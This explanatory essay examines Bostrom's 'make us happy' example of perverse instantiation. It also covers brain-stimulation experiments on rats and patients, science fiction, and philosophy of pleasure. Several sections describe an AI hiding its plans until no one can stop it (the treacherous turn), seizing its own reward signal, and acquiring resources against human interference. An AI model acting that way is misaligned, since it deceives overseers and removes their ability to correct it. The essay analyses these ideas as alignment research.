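# "Make us happy" and the pleasure-centre electrodes: Bostrom's example of perverse instantiation

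## What Bostrom's example says and what it is meant to show

"Make us happy" is a thought experiment from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if people built machines much cleverer than any human being. Someone builds such a machine and gives it the goal of making people happy, and the machine does so by putting electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom was then a professor of philosophy at Oxford and director of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival. He uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general fields (p. 52).

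The book's main argument, on pages 115 and 116, has three parts. First, the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power that nobody can stop it from doing what it chooses. Second, high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine could care only about calculating the digits of pi. Third, almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and remove threats, and humans might count as both. Bostrom concludes that human extinction could easily follow.

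A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Something has instrumental value for an agent when it matters only because it helps the agent achieve a final goal. For most people, money has instrumental value.

An obvious solution is to choose a kind goal instead of one about pi and program it carefully. The legal scholar John Danaher calls this the careful programming objection in a 2014 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The "make us happy" passage is part of Bostrom's answer to it. He calls the danger perverse instantiation, which means satisfying the stated criteria of a final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it.

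### From smiles to the bliss loop

Bostrom starts on page 120 with a crude goal, "make us smile". The AI paralyses everybody's facial muscles into a constant beam. It prefers this to usual methods such as telling jokes because a permanent smile realises the goal to a greater degree than a few seconds of smiling.

The programmers then revise the goal to ask for smiles without direct interference with the facial muscles. The AI obeys the ban literally but produces the same smiles by stimulating the part of the motor cortex (the brain region that drives movement) that controls those muscles.

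An AI can make people smile without making them happy, so Bostrom next considers the goal "make us happy", which specifies the feeling instead of its outward sign. The AI pursues this goal by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

This step includes a large concession to the programmers. Computer languages have no built-in term for happiness, and on pages 185 and 186 Bostrom explains that a programmer would have to define it all the way down to mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. For the sake of the example he supposes that they have somehow given the AI the goal of making us happy. He wants a failure that remains after that problem is out of the way. (Whether electrodes would in fact make anybody happy is a separate question, for a later section.)

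Bostrom adds that electrodes are a rather inefficient method. He suggests an AI would more plausibly begin by uploading us, which means running our minds on computers by emulating our particular brains in detail. It could then give each upload the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of ecstasy, and replay this "bliss loop" forever on fast hardware.

Bostrom states the goal as "make us happy" on page 120, but his comparison on page 121 supposes that the AI is to maximise our pleasure. The loop is clearly better than the electrodes only under the second wording. Bostrom adds that the digital minds must count as "us". If the AI's definition of "us" covers only living human bodies, the loop does nothing for the goal and the electrodes are again the better option.

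The last two goals on the list are to avoid the pangs of a bad conscience and to maximise a reward signal. An AI with the first goal removes the part of itself that produces guilt, and an AI with the second takes control of the signal and holds it at full strength.

An earlier version of the example, on page 119, follows the AI as it becomes more capable. Its final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it has only ordinary means, so it gives helpful answers, shows a delightful personality and earns money. It gets better at all of these as its abilities grow. Eventually it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more fully and reliably. It implants them if it already has a decisive strategic advantage, and otherwise may hide the idea until nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this kind of switch a treacherous turn.

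In this version, the AI's goal stays the same while its options grow, and in the early period it has nothing to hide. The sponsor can therefore learn little from a long record of good service about what the AI will do once brain surgery is one of its options.

### The argument in five premises

Bostrom leaves the reasoning in prose. One can reconstruct it like this:

1. The AI takes whatever action it expects to realise its final goal to the greatest degree.
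2. Some outcome that nobody intended satisfies the goal, as specified, more fully than any intended outcome does.
3. The AI is able to find that outcome and bring it about.
4. The AI cares about our intentions only instrumentally.
5. Nobody can stop it.

The AI will therefore bring about an outcome nobody intended. This conclusion holds whatever that outcome is, and Bostrom offers the electrodes only as an illustration.

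The fourth premise adds less than it seems to. If the final goal mentions only happiness, the first premise already implies that our intentions matter to the AI only where they help or hinder producing it. A question for later is whether anyone would build a machine that way if it could understand what we meant. The fifth premise is needed to make the fault a catastrophe, because without it people could switch the machine off after the first few operations.

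Critics have challenged the first premise. In the comments under *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, one reader cited the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people "satisfice", meaning that they take the first answer that is good enough instead of optimising. An AI could be built to do the same. Bostrom considers this idea on pages 124 and 125, using paperclips in place of happiness. If the AI stops searching as soon as it finds a plan with a 95 per cent chance of success, the extreme plan also passes that test, and nothing guarantees that the AI will find a humanly sensible plan first.

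That reply shows that satisficing does not guarantee safety, but it does not show that a satisficing machine would usually go wrong. A machine that only had to meet a low standard would probably not choose brain surgery on eight billion people first. The example is most convincing when applied to an AI that maximises.

### The same choice in numbers

Suppose such an AI scores each outcome by multiplying each person's daily minutes of pleasure by the intensity of that pleasure, with the intensity of an ordinary good day set at 1. All the figures here are invented.

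| Option | Minutes | Intensity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary good day (16 hours awake) | 960 | 1 | 960 |
| A permanent drug drip | 1,440 | 5 | 7,200 |
| Electrodes, day and night | 1,440 | 10 | 14,400 |
| A bliss loop at 1,000 times normal speed | 1,440,000 | 10 | 14,400,000 |

The electrodes score fifteen times as high as the good day, and the loop scores a thousand times as high as the electrodes. A thousandfold speedup is modest by the book's standards, since on page 53 Bostrom imagines an emulated mind running 10,000 times faster than a biological brain.

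If the programmers ban electrodes, an AI that can upload people doesn't change its plan, because the loop was already its first choice. An AI that can't upload people switches to the drip, which still scores seven and a half times as much as the good day. If they ban the drip too, it looks for another option. Each ban removes only one row from the table, so the good day wins only after the programmers have removed every row above 960, and they can remove only the rows they have thought of. The earlier ban on interfering with facial muscles failed for the same reason.

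Simple changes to the scoring rule don't make the good day win. If a replayed minute counts only once, the loop drops from 14.4 million to 10, and the AI goes back to electrodes. If the programmers cap intensity at 1, electrodes still score 1,440 against the good day's 960, because they also work during hours when people would otherwise be asleep. For the good day to win reliably, the rule would have to include the other things people value in it, such as friends or getting something done. Bostrom says (p. 187) that writing out a complete goal of that kind by hand looks hopelessly out of reach.

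### Should a goal with no visible flaw still worry us?

Bostrom ends the passage, on page 122, with a more general claim. He says that even if we think as hard as we can and find no perverse instantiation of a proposed final goal, we should remain concerned, because a superintelligence is far shrewder than we are and may find one.

The examples alone are weak support for this. Bostrom picked them because they fail, so they don't show how often goals fail. He gives better evidence in Box 9 (pages 154 and 155), which describes real searches that met their criterion in ways nobody expected. In one, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator without a capacitor, a part that seemed indispensable. When they examined the winning circuit, they first concluded that it should not work. It was using the tracks of its circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from computers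 elsewhere in the laboratory, which it then amplified. In another case, biologists bred flour beetles for smaller populations. The beetles became less fertile and developed more slowly, as one might expect, but they also became more cannibalistic.

Neither search was intelligent, which makes the cases more telling. They show that a criterion can have solutions its designers never imagined, but not that every criterion has a disastrous one.

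One participant in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion offered a goal said to have no perverse instantiation. The AI is to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone, disturbing the world or in any way preventing it from going on as usual. This is a better attempt than the ban on touching facial muscles, because it excludes bad outcomes as a class instead of one at a time. It could still fail. Making ten paperclips disturbs the world slightly, so the AI needs some measure of how much disturbance is too much, and Bostrom warns on page 141 that a measure which differs from ours would lead to bad trade-offs. He also grants there that a goal of limited impact is more likely to be feasible than an ambitious one. But the restriction doesn't help with "make us happy", because nobody can make the human race happy and leave the world going on as usual.

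The more searching objection comes from philosophy of religion. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) starts from the problem of evil. Critics of belief in God point to suffering that seems to serve no greater good, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, and infer that it probably serves none. Sceptical theists reject this inference because human beings are limited and God may have reasons we cannot grasp. But someone who accepts this reply and then finds a bleeding child tied to a tree seems to have no confident reason to help, because for all anyone knows this suffering too is necessary for some greater good.

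Danaher sees the same move in Bostrom's treacherous turn. An AI behaves well in repeated tests, and its makers infer that it is safe. Bostrom rejects this inference because a superior mind could be hiding long-term plans. Danaher draws two opposite lessons and declines to choose between them. One is that Bostrom's reasoning is absurd, a restricted version of David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and that we should continue testing cautiously. The other is that Bostrom is right, and that we should therefore be far more worried than he is and shut down AI research.

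Danaher aims his objection at the treacherous turn, so applying it to page 122 extends it, but it arguably fits page 122 more closely. The theist's critic concludes that there is no justifying good after looking for one and finding none, and the programmer rules out a perverse instantiation in the same way. The reply to both is that a greater mind would see more than they can.

On page 117 of his book, Bostrom argues that good behaviour under test is weak evidence that an AI is friendly, because friendly and unfriendly AIs would both behave well in order to get out. He therefore has an explanation of why the AI might start behaving badly, whereas Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise needs no account of why it might not. In note 3 on page 283, he keeps testing as one safety measure among several, since bad behaviour in a test is a clear warning even though good behaviour is no proof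 of safety. On page 124, he denies that failure is unavoidable and claims that convincing oneself one has a solution is much easier than finding one.

None of this quite settles the case where people have searched a goal for flaws and found none, and no AI is trying to deceive them. In another invented example, sixty of a hundred proposed goals have flaws that people can find, thirty have flaws that only a superintelligence would find, and ten have none. A thorough search removes the sixty, but thirty of the remaining forty are still flawed, so Bostrom's worry is fully justified. If instead eighty-nine goals have flaws that people can find and one has a flaw that only a superintelligence would find, eleven goals survive the search and only one of them is flawed. In both cases, finding no flaw is some evidence that a goal has none, so Bostrom need not go as far as the sceptical theist, but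 the strength of his worry depends almost entirely on how many flaws people cannot find.

Nobody knows that number. Bostrom comes closest with a tentative rule in note 5 on page 283. If people have been certain N times that a system was now safe, and were wrong every time, they should not put the chance that it is safe the next time above 1/(N + 1). After three such mistakes, the limit is one in four. The rule is based on people's record of overconfidence and gives no estimate for a goal that nobody has tried yet.

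In the 2015 paper, Danaher suggested that an existing system, perhaps IBM's Watson, might already be hiding its abilities. After criticism from the researcher Kaj Sotala, he concedes in a later summary for IEET that this went too far, but he still complains that we have little idea what warning signs to look for. In the 2014 post on perverse instantiation, he had already said that he could not tell which far-fetched possibilities deserve to be taken seriously once a superintelligence is involved.

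That difficulty also affects the approach Bostrom himself prefers. On page 141 he suggests giving the AI a goal along the lines of achieving what we would have wished if we had thought about it long and hard. This final goal also looks sensible, but by the standard of page 122 we should not be much reassured if we find nothing wrong with it, and Bostrom does not say what would reassure us.

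## The experiments, stories and AI writing behind the electrodes

Bostrom gives his sources for wireheading in endnote 5 to chapter 8. He says the science-fiction writer Larry Niven seems to have coined the word. He also cites a 2011 paper on artificial agents by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, and two works on brain stimulation, the earlier of which is James Olds and Peter Milner's 1954 report of experiments. Oddly, he attaches this note to the AI that seizes its own reward signal rather than the one that puts electrodes in people. The word covers both, although they are quite different problems and the electrodes in brains came first.

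### Rats that worked for a current

The discovery was an accident. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds was sending quarter-second bursts of current into the brain of a rat in an open field when he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received one. Nobody definitively verified where the electrode's tip was, but *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that an X-ray suggested it was in or near the septal area. The septal area is in the middle of the brain, just above the hypothalamus.

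Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, then let rats control the current themselves. Each rat had an electrode in its brain and a lever that closed the circuit. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes a routine in which the lever worked for three hours, then did nothing for thirty minutes. The experimenters divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed the lever at least once.

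They tested fifteen rats. These are some of the results, as given in the revision notes SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*:

| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
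| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal rats pressed steadily and largely gave up once the lever stopped working. The caudate rat seemed indifferent. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate left the lever alone while the current was on, which suggests that stimulation there was unpleasant. One or two rats per site is very little evidence, and the measure is coarse, since a rat that pressed only twice a minute could score 100 per cent.

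*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) shows much more clearly how hard the animals would work. Without any current, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it was in their way, and five times an hour or less after that. When pressing the pedal stimulated the most effective sites, they pressed it up to 7,000 times an hour.

Olds considered whether pressing the pedal was just a compulsion that set in when a rat sat in a small box next to it. So he had rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day, before they had received any current, took over 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds by day four. They had learned where the current was and were running to get it. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats running for brain stimulation put up with far more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food and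 were running for a meal.

These results undermined the standard theory of the time, which held that a reward is only relief from a need such as hunger. The current rewarded Olds's rats without relieving any need. Bostrom's example also depends on reward being separable from its usual causes. If a current can produce the reward directly, an AI can skip the food, friends and good news that normally produce it.

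The phrase "pleasure centres" hides a good deal of variation, however. One rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day. When it had the whole day, it pressed about 1,000 times in 24 hours. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus showed no such limit and continued until they were exhausted. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and went back to the same rate. An AI that wanted round-the-clock results would have to choose its site carefully, though this would hardly trouble a superintelligence. (Pressing a pedal shows what a rat will work for, and what human patients felt under stimulation is a matter for the next section.)

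### Stories in which happiness is compulsory

Niven's stories refer to a grimmer version of these experiments, in which the rats press the lever and ignore food until they die. Olds's rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus eventually fell asleep, but in other experiments rats did starve themselves when they had only a limited time each day to choose between food and stimulation.

Bostrom dates Niven's use of the word to 1973, citing the story "The Defenseless Dead", but the idea was already central to Niven's novella "Death by Ecstasy", first published in 1969 as "The Organleggers". A policeman investigates the death of a friend who starved with a current running into the pleasure centre of his brain, and finds that criminals had wired him up to make murder look like addiction. So Niven had already imagined one person forcing this pleasure on another, but the murderers did not care whether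 their victim was happy.

Older stories had machines that cared about people, or at least acted as if they did. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots arrive with orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over all the work and forbid anything risky, until people have nothing left to do. When the robots' inventor tries to stop them, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up contented.

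James Gunn's *The Joy Makers* (1961) begins with a company that sells happiness as a service. By the end, a machine keeps the people left on Earth in womb-like cells, where they live in pleasant illusions. A visitor from a colony on Venus has to work out what happened to them.

Williamson's story is close to Bostrom's argument. The inventor meant well, the robots follow their orders, and by the time he sees the problem nobody can stop them. It is hard to tell whether Bostrom had either story in mind. His bibliography includes a book by Gunn about Isaac Asimov, but not *The Joy Makers*. A story can make an outcome vivid without giving any reason to expect it. Those reasons have to come from people writing about how somebody might actually program such a machine.

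### From smiling faces to a dopamine drip

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way of making superintelligent machines safe. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as basic values. Human happiness would serve as the more intelligent machines' reward, so they would try to produce it.

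Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this would be a disaster. Loosemore (2014) quotes the main exchanges in the dispute in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, which attacks this whole family of scenarios. In his 2008 version, Yudkowsky asks whether a neural network that has learned to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley in the same class as a real smile. If so, an AI that used the network as its measure of success, and had enough power, might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. While the AI was weak, it would have seemed to work well because it could not yet make them.

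Hibbard had replied to an earlier draft in 2006. He objected that Yudkowsky's AI was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley from a human face.

This is a good objection to one version of the story. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, retells it with an AI that sets out to maximise happiness, notices that happy people tend to smile, and adopts smiles as its measure. An AI that reasoned like that would be rather stupid. But in Yudkowsky's version, training has already fixed the AI's goal. The AI may know exactly how a smiley differs from a face and still pursue smileys, because both satisfy that goal.

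Yudkowsky made roughly this reply in 2011. He accused his critics of imagining a ghost in the machine, an agent that reads its own code and corrects the programmer's mistakes. He also argued that better training data would not fix the proposal. Even a million examples might not exclude every smiley the AI could invent, and if they did, the AI would fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

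The same 2011 text has an example similar to Bostrom's project sponsor with electrodes in the brain. Yudkowsky considers an AI whose goal is for its programmers to be satisfied with its code, and points out that rewiring the programmers' brains might satisfy them more fully than any change to the code.

The bliss loop also has a clear predecessor. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) imagines a "Golem Genie", an unstoppable being that will enforce whatever moral theory a person gives it, exactly as stated, throughout the universe. Someone gives it hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. The genie then fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasant experience possible.

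They also consider what happens if the goal is specifically human pleasure. On the account of neuroscience they use, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain small regions of the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine could therefore use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to apply the maximum gloss to everything people feel, or alter their brains so that they felt maximum pleasure while lying motionless on the ground. A goal of satisfying people's desires leads to much the same result, because making everyone want to lie on the ground is easier than building a world that satisfies billions of conflicting wishes.

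In the same year the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. Dopamine is one of the brain's chemical messengers and is linked with reward.

By 2014, little in "make us happy" was entirely new. Bostrom lists Muehlhauser and Helm in his bibliography, but not Hibbard's 2001 proposal or Marcus's article. In endnote 4, attached to the story of the sponsor, he credits Yudkowsky with stressing that a safety measure can work in one setting and fail catastrophically when the setting changes.

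Bostrom mostly added a new way of combining existing ideas. Muehlhauser and Helm's genie can make new minds because its goal is pleasure, no matter whose. Bostrom's AI has to make *us* happy, so he brings in uploading, which lets the people themselves end up in the loop. He also puts the goals in a sequence, so that the reader sees a programmer fix one fault and run into another.

Bostrom's most important addition is the treacherous turn. In Yudkowsky's smiley example, the AI behaves well at first because it has no better option. The AI that serves Bostrom's sponsor may already have found a better option and be hiding it, which makes the fault much harder to catch in time.

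### Two things called wireheading

On page 122, Bostrom uses "wireheading" to mean an AI taking control of its own reward. Programmers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a numerical reward for doing well. If an AI's final goal is to maximise that number, it has a reason to please its trainers only while that is the best way to get a high number. It loses that reason once it can take over the mechanism that produces the number.

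Ring and Orseau studied this possibility with idealised mathematical agents. They gave the agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change its own inputs. An agent that seeks reward will use the box to show itself the highest reward, whatever is happening outside. Muehlhauser and Helm cite the paper for this danger, then set such agents aside to consider an AI whose goals are about the state of the world rather than the size of a signal.

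The AI that implants electrodes in people is of that kind. Suppose its programmers give it a perfect, tamper-proof gauge of human happiness. The AI implants the electrodes and the reading goes up. If electrodes really do make people happy, the reading is correct. The fault is in the goal, which gives the highest score to something nobody wanted, and not in the gauge or the channel that carries its signal to the AI.

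The two problems therefore need different remedies. Bostrom suggests on page 133 that an AI's makers could stop it from seizing its own reward by rewarding it with secret strings of numbers, generated before they built it and stored where they could quickly destroy them. The AI could not get these strings by tampering with itself. But if its makers gave it the strings according to how happy people were, implanting electrodes would still be an excellent way to get them.

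Yudkowsky's AI fills the world with smileys, which its reward mechanism misclassifies as happy people. This example fits neither description, because the smileys make nobody happy and the AI doesn't alter the mechanism.

Bostrom argues on pages 122 and 123 that an AI that has seized its own reward signal would still be dangerous. A heroin addict may ignore the rest of the world but still has to secure the next dose, and the AI's goal likewise includes future reward as well as present reward. Holding the signal at its maximum may take almost none of the AI's ability, which leaves the rest free for protecting the signal. It can always build another backup system, or more computers to look for new defences if it runs out of ideas. He concludes that such an AI, if nobody could stop it, would go on acquiring resources without limit. It would be indifferent to our happiness, and we would be an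 obstacle to it.

Muehlhauser and Helm suggest the less alarming possibility that a reward-seeking agent of the present kind may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. Bostrom grants in note 7 on page 282 that some designs might lead an AI to incapacitate itself safely, but he thinks this could easily go wrong. Ring and Orseau's other main result partly supports him. They argue that, under reasonable conditions, a reward-seeking agent whose code the outside world can alter will behave exactly like one whose only task is to survive.

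The disagreement is largely about whether the AI understands that it runs on a machine that somebody could damage or switch off. An AI capable of gaining a decisive strategic advantage would presumably understand this.

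## Would electrodes or a repeated minute of bliss make us happy?

Bostrom's example works only if the electrodes satisfy the goal. If they leave people miserable, the AI has failed, and a smarter one would do something else. So the example depends largely on what "happy" means.

"Happy" can mean feeling good, being satisfied with your life, or having a life that is going well. In *Towards a functional neuroanatomy of pleasure and happiness*, the neuroscientists Morten Kringelbach and Kent Berridge use Aristotle's word eudaimonia for the third meaning, which they describe as a life with meaningful values and a sense of engagement.

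Electrodes could plausibly produce good feelings. Satisfaction would be harder to produce because it is a judgement, and someone in permanent ecstasy may be unable to judge anything, though an AI that could stimulate pleasure could perhaps stimulate approval too. If happiness means a life that goes well, electrodes fail on most accounts because they can't provide friends or worthwhile work.

Lying still all day does not by itself rule out happiness. People with locked-in syndrome think clearly but can move little more than an eye or an eyelid. Berridge and Kringelbach (2011) cite a survey of people with the syndrome in which 72 per cent of those who answered said they were moderately happy.

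Bostrom's own comparison on page 121 is about pleasure, which is the meaning that favours the electrodes most. Even there, the evidence is mixed.

### What patients felt

Unlike rats, people can describe how electrical brain stimulation feels. In the 1950s, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in the brains of institutionalized patients. He gave some of them a button to control the current themselves.

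His most famous patient, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and a long history of suicidal depression. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) describe trying to change his sexual orientation. They stimulated his septal area, the region where Olds and Milner had their best results in rats, and used the resulting arousal to get him to have sex with a woman. They write that he reported pleasure and euphoria. According to Kringelbach and Berridge's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, in Scientific American, he pressed the stimulation button some 1,500 times in one three-hour session, or about once every seven seconds, and protested vigorously when the session ended.

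Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that the patient enjoyed the stimulation much. Heath's reports never quote him as saying that it felt good. The current made him want sex and want to press the button again, but it never brought him to orgasm or served as a substitute for sex. Heath himself had concluded from two patients, in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

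*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a later and more disturbing case. Doctors had put an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain, but she found that it also gave her erotic sensations. These were best with a continuous current at 75 per cent of the maximum and short bursts at full power.

Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes an account of what happened next. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged for limits on her access to it, then soon demanded it back. She had bouts of abnormally fast heartbeat, and eventually she had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost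 completely inactive. It is hard to call her happy in any sense, although she kept choosing the current.

The best human case for Bostrom comes from Tübingen in Germany. A 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages while the patient rated his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10. The science writer Lone Frank gives these results in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*:

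| Volts | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They settled on 3 volts, where both feelings were roughly normal. The next day the patient asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and he and two colleagues discussed the case in a 2012 paper, *How Happy Is Too Happy?*

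The patient rated how he felt, so his answers are better evidence of pleasure than button presses. But they come from one very anxious man in one session, and some of the improvement may have been relief. They also show that more current is not always better, since an AI maximising this man's pleasure would have stopped at about 4 volts.

Other patients with electrodes in the same region felt no pleasure from them. Thomas Schlaepfer, one of Synofzik's co-authors, reported in 2008 on depressed patients who usually could not tell whether the current was on. When his team switched it on, one man said that he was in Cologne, had never seen the cathedral and planned to go, which he did the next day.

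Berridge and Kringelbach also describe a man with Parkinson's disease who laughed when doctors stimulated his subthalamic nucleus, a small brain region involved in movement. The laughter amused him at first but then annoyed him, and he eventually asked whether the doctors could stop it. His case is fairly close to Bostrom's "make us smile" example.

### Wanting and liking

Berridge and Kringelbach explain these cases by separating wanting, which is being driven towards something, from liking, which is enjoying it. The two normally go together, but they think most of the famous electrodes produced a lot of wanting and not much liking.

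Researchers measure liking in animals by filming their faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes, and gape and shake their heads at bitter ones. In Scientific American, the researchers report that mice with unusually high levels of dopamine ran faster towards sweet food but licked their lips no more than other mice. Rats without dopamine would starve unless fed, but they still licked their lips at sweet tastes. When current from an electrode drove rats to eat sugary food, the rats wiped their mouths and shook their heads as if the food had turned bitter.

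This is good evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately. It is weaker evidence about how the electrodes felt, because a current could spoil the taste of sugar and still be pleasant in itself. The argument about B-19 is weaker still, because it depends largely on what Heath did not quote him as saying.

They also don't rule out that an electrode could work. Their article describes an amputee with pain in his missing limb. Stimulating his brain stem relieved the pain and gave him deep feelings of pleasure.

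They think the real pleasure centres may be "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat and probably no more than a cubic centimetre in a person. Intense pleasure seems to need all the hotspots to act together, and it fades if one stops.

Researchers are still finding new hedonic hotspots. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, injected three drugs, on separate days, into a region at the base of the rat brain that receives signals about smell. In one part of that region, the hotspot, each drug made the rats show more liking for sugar water. In a neighbouring part, none of the drugs did, and one slightly reduced it. But even in the hotspot, the rats showed no signs of liking before they got the sugar water, so the drugs amplified the pleasure it already gave them.

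A superintelligence would soon get around these problems. If ordinary electrodes only made people crave more current, it could stimulate all the hotspots at once, and if that only amplified pleasure from another source, it could add a taste of sugar. The cases of the amputee and the man in Tübingen suggest that some kinds of brain stimulation can produce pleasure.

This reply assumes that the AI's goal is pleasure itself rather than a sign of it. If the programmers had defined happiness as repeatedly choosing the same thing, the AI could fill the world with people like Portenoy's patient and score very well.

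### If the pleasure is real

Suppose the AI gets it right, and everyone with electrodes feels wonderful all day. Is anything wrong?

The philosopher J.J.C. Smart discussed a similar case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), with Olds and Milner's rats in mind. He imagined people who work a few hours a week and spend much of the rest of their time using a switch to electrify various parts of their brains. Smart thought this was surely not what all our ethical planning should lead to, even though he was a utilitarian and judged actions by how much happiness they produce.

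His explanation is that when we call people happy, we mean that they are contented and enjoying themselves, but we also express approval of that kind of contentment. Someone who would hate to become an electrode user can therefore agree that the user is contented and still refuse to call him happy. On this account, whether the AI has made us happy depends partly on who is speaking, and programmers who would deny it before the operation might well agree afterwards.

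Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a more attractive offer. Neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You could choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you would think they were real. Nozick expected people to refuse. He argued that we want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them, and that we want to be a certain kind of person, which we would not be while floating in a tank.

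Bostrom's electrodes offer less than Nozick's experience machine, whose user at least believes that she has written a novel. The electrodes provide only pleasure, so anyone who refuses the machine for Nozick's reasons should refuse the electrodes too.

But people may refuse for other reasons. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. 87 per cent chose to stay when told that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, 46 per cent when told nothing about their real lives, and 50 per cent when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered most to them, far more should have left. Many seem to have preferred whatever life they already had, which psychologists call status quo bias.

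Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove this bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half outside it. More than four-fifths of his respondents had refused Nozick's original offer, but opinion on the stranger was split almost evenly. So the bias explains only part of the refusal, because about half of De Brigard's students were willing to leave a familiar life for a reality they knew nothing about.

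A hedonist, for whom only pleasure counts, can welcome these surveys. If we refuse partly out of habit, our refusal is a poor guide to what is valuable. The hedonist can then accept Bostrom's outcome and say that a world of people in permanent ecstasy has gone extremely well. This position is consistent, but it commits the hedonist to preferring that world to one with slightly less pleasure and all the friendship, discovery and love that people now value. Even a good outcome would still be a perverse instantiation if the programmers never intended it.

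Smart's users operate their own switch and Nozick's subjects can refuse, but Bostrom's AI acts without anyone's consent. People who disagree about pleasure can still object to this. If a good life means getting what you want, the AI is imposing something most people do not want. If people have a right to decide what happens to their own brains, the AI violates that right however good they feel afterwards. Even someone who would happily take the electrodes can object to forcing them on others. Only a strict hedonist has to say that the lack of consent does not matter in itself.

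Getting people's consent afterwards would not help much. B-19 protested when his session ended, but a person who craved the current without enjoying it would protest too. If stimulation makes people want more of it, the AI could win almost everyone's approval whether or not it had done them any good.

### One minute, over and over

The bliss loop brings extra problems because the AI has to upload people first. In *Mind Uploading*, David Chalmers (2014) considers two main routes. One gradually replaces the parts of the brain, and the other scans the brain and loads the result into a computer.

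If a scan leaves the brain intact, the original person is still there, so the upload looks like a copy. It is hard to see why destroying the brain afterwards would turn the copy into the original. Gradual replacement is a more promising way to survive, since replacing one per cent of your brain with a perfect substitute presumably doesn't kill you, and neither does replacing the next one per cent. An AI that scanned and uploaded us instead might make the copies very happy without making us happy.

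The upload also has to be conscious. Chalmers argues that it would be. He imagines surgeons replacing a man's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. If the man's experience faded along the way, he would go on saying that he saw bright red when he saw a tepid pink, and Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience. In the philosopher John Searle's version of the operation, the patient goes blind but hears his own voice saying that he sees a red object.

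In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) raises another possibility, that the amount of experience might shrink while its quality stayed the same, so the man would have nothing to notice. This weakens Chalmers's argument, although Bostrom points out that uploads might be conscious anyway.

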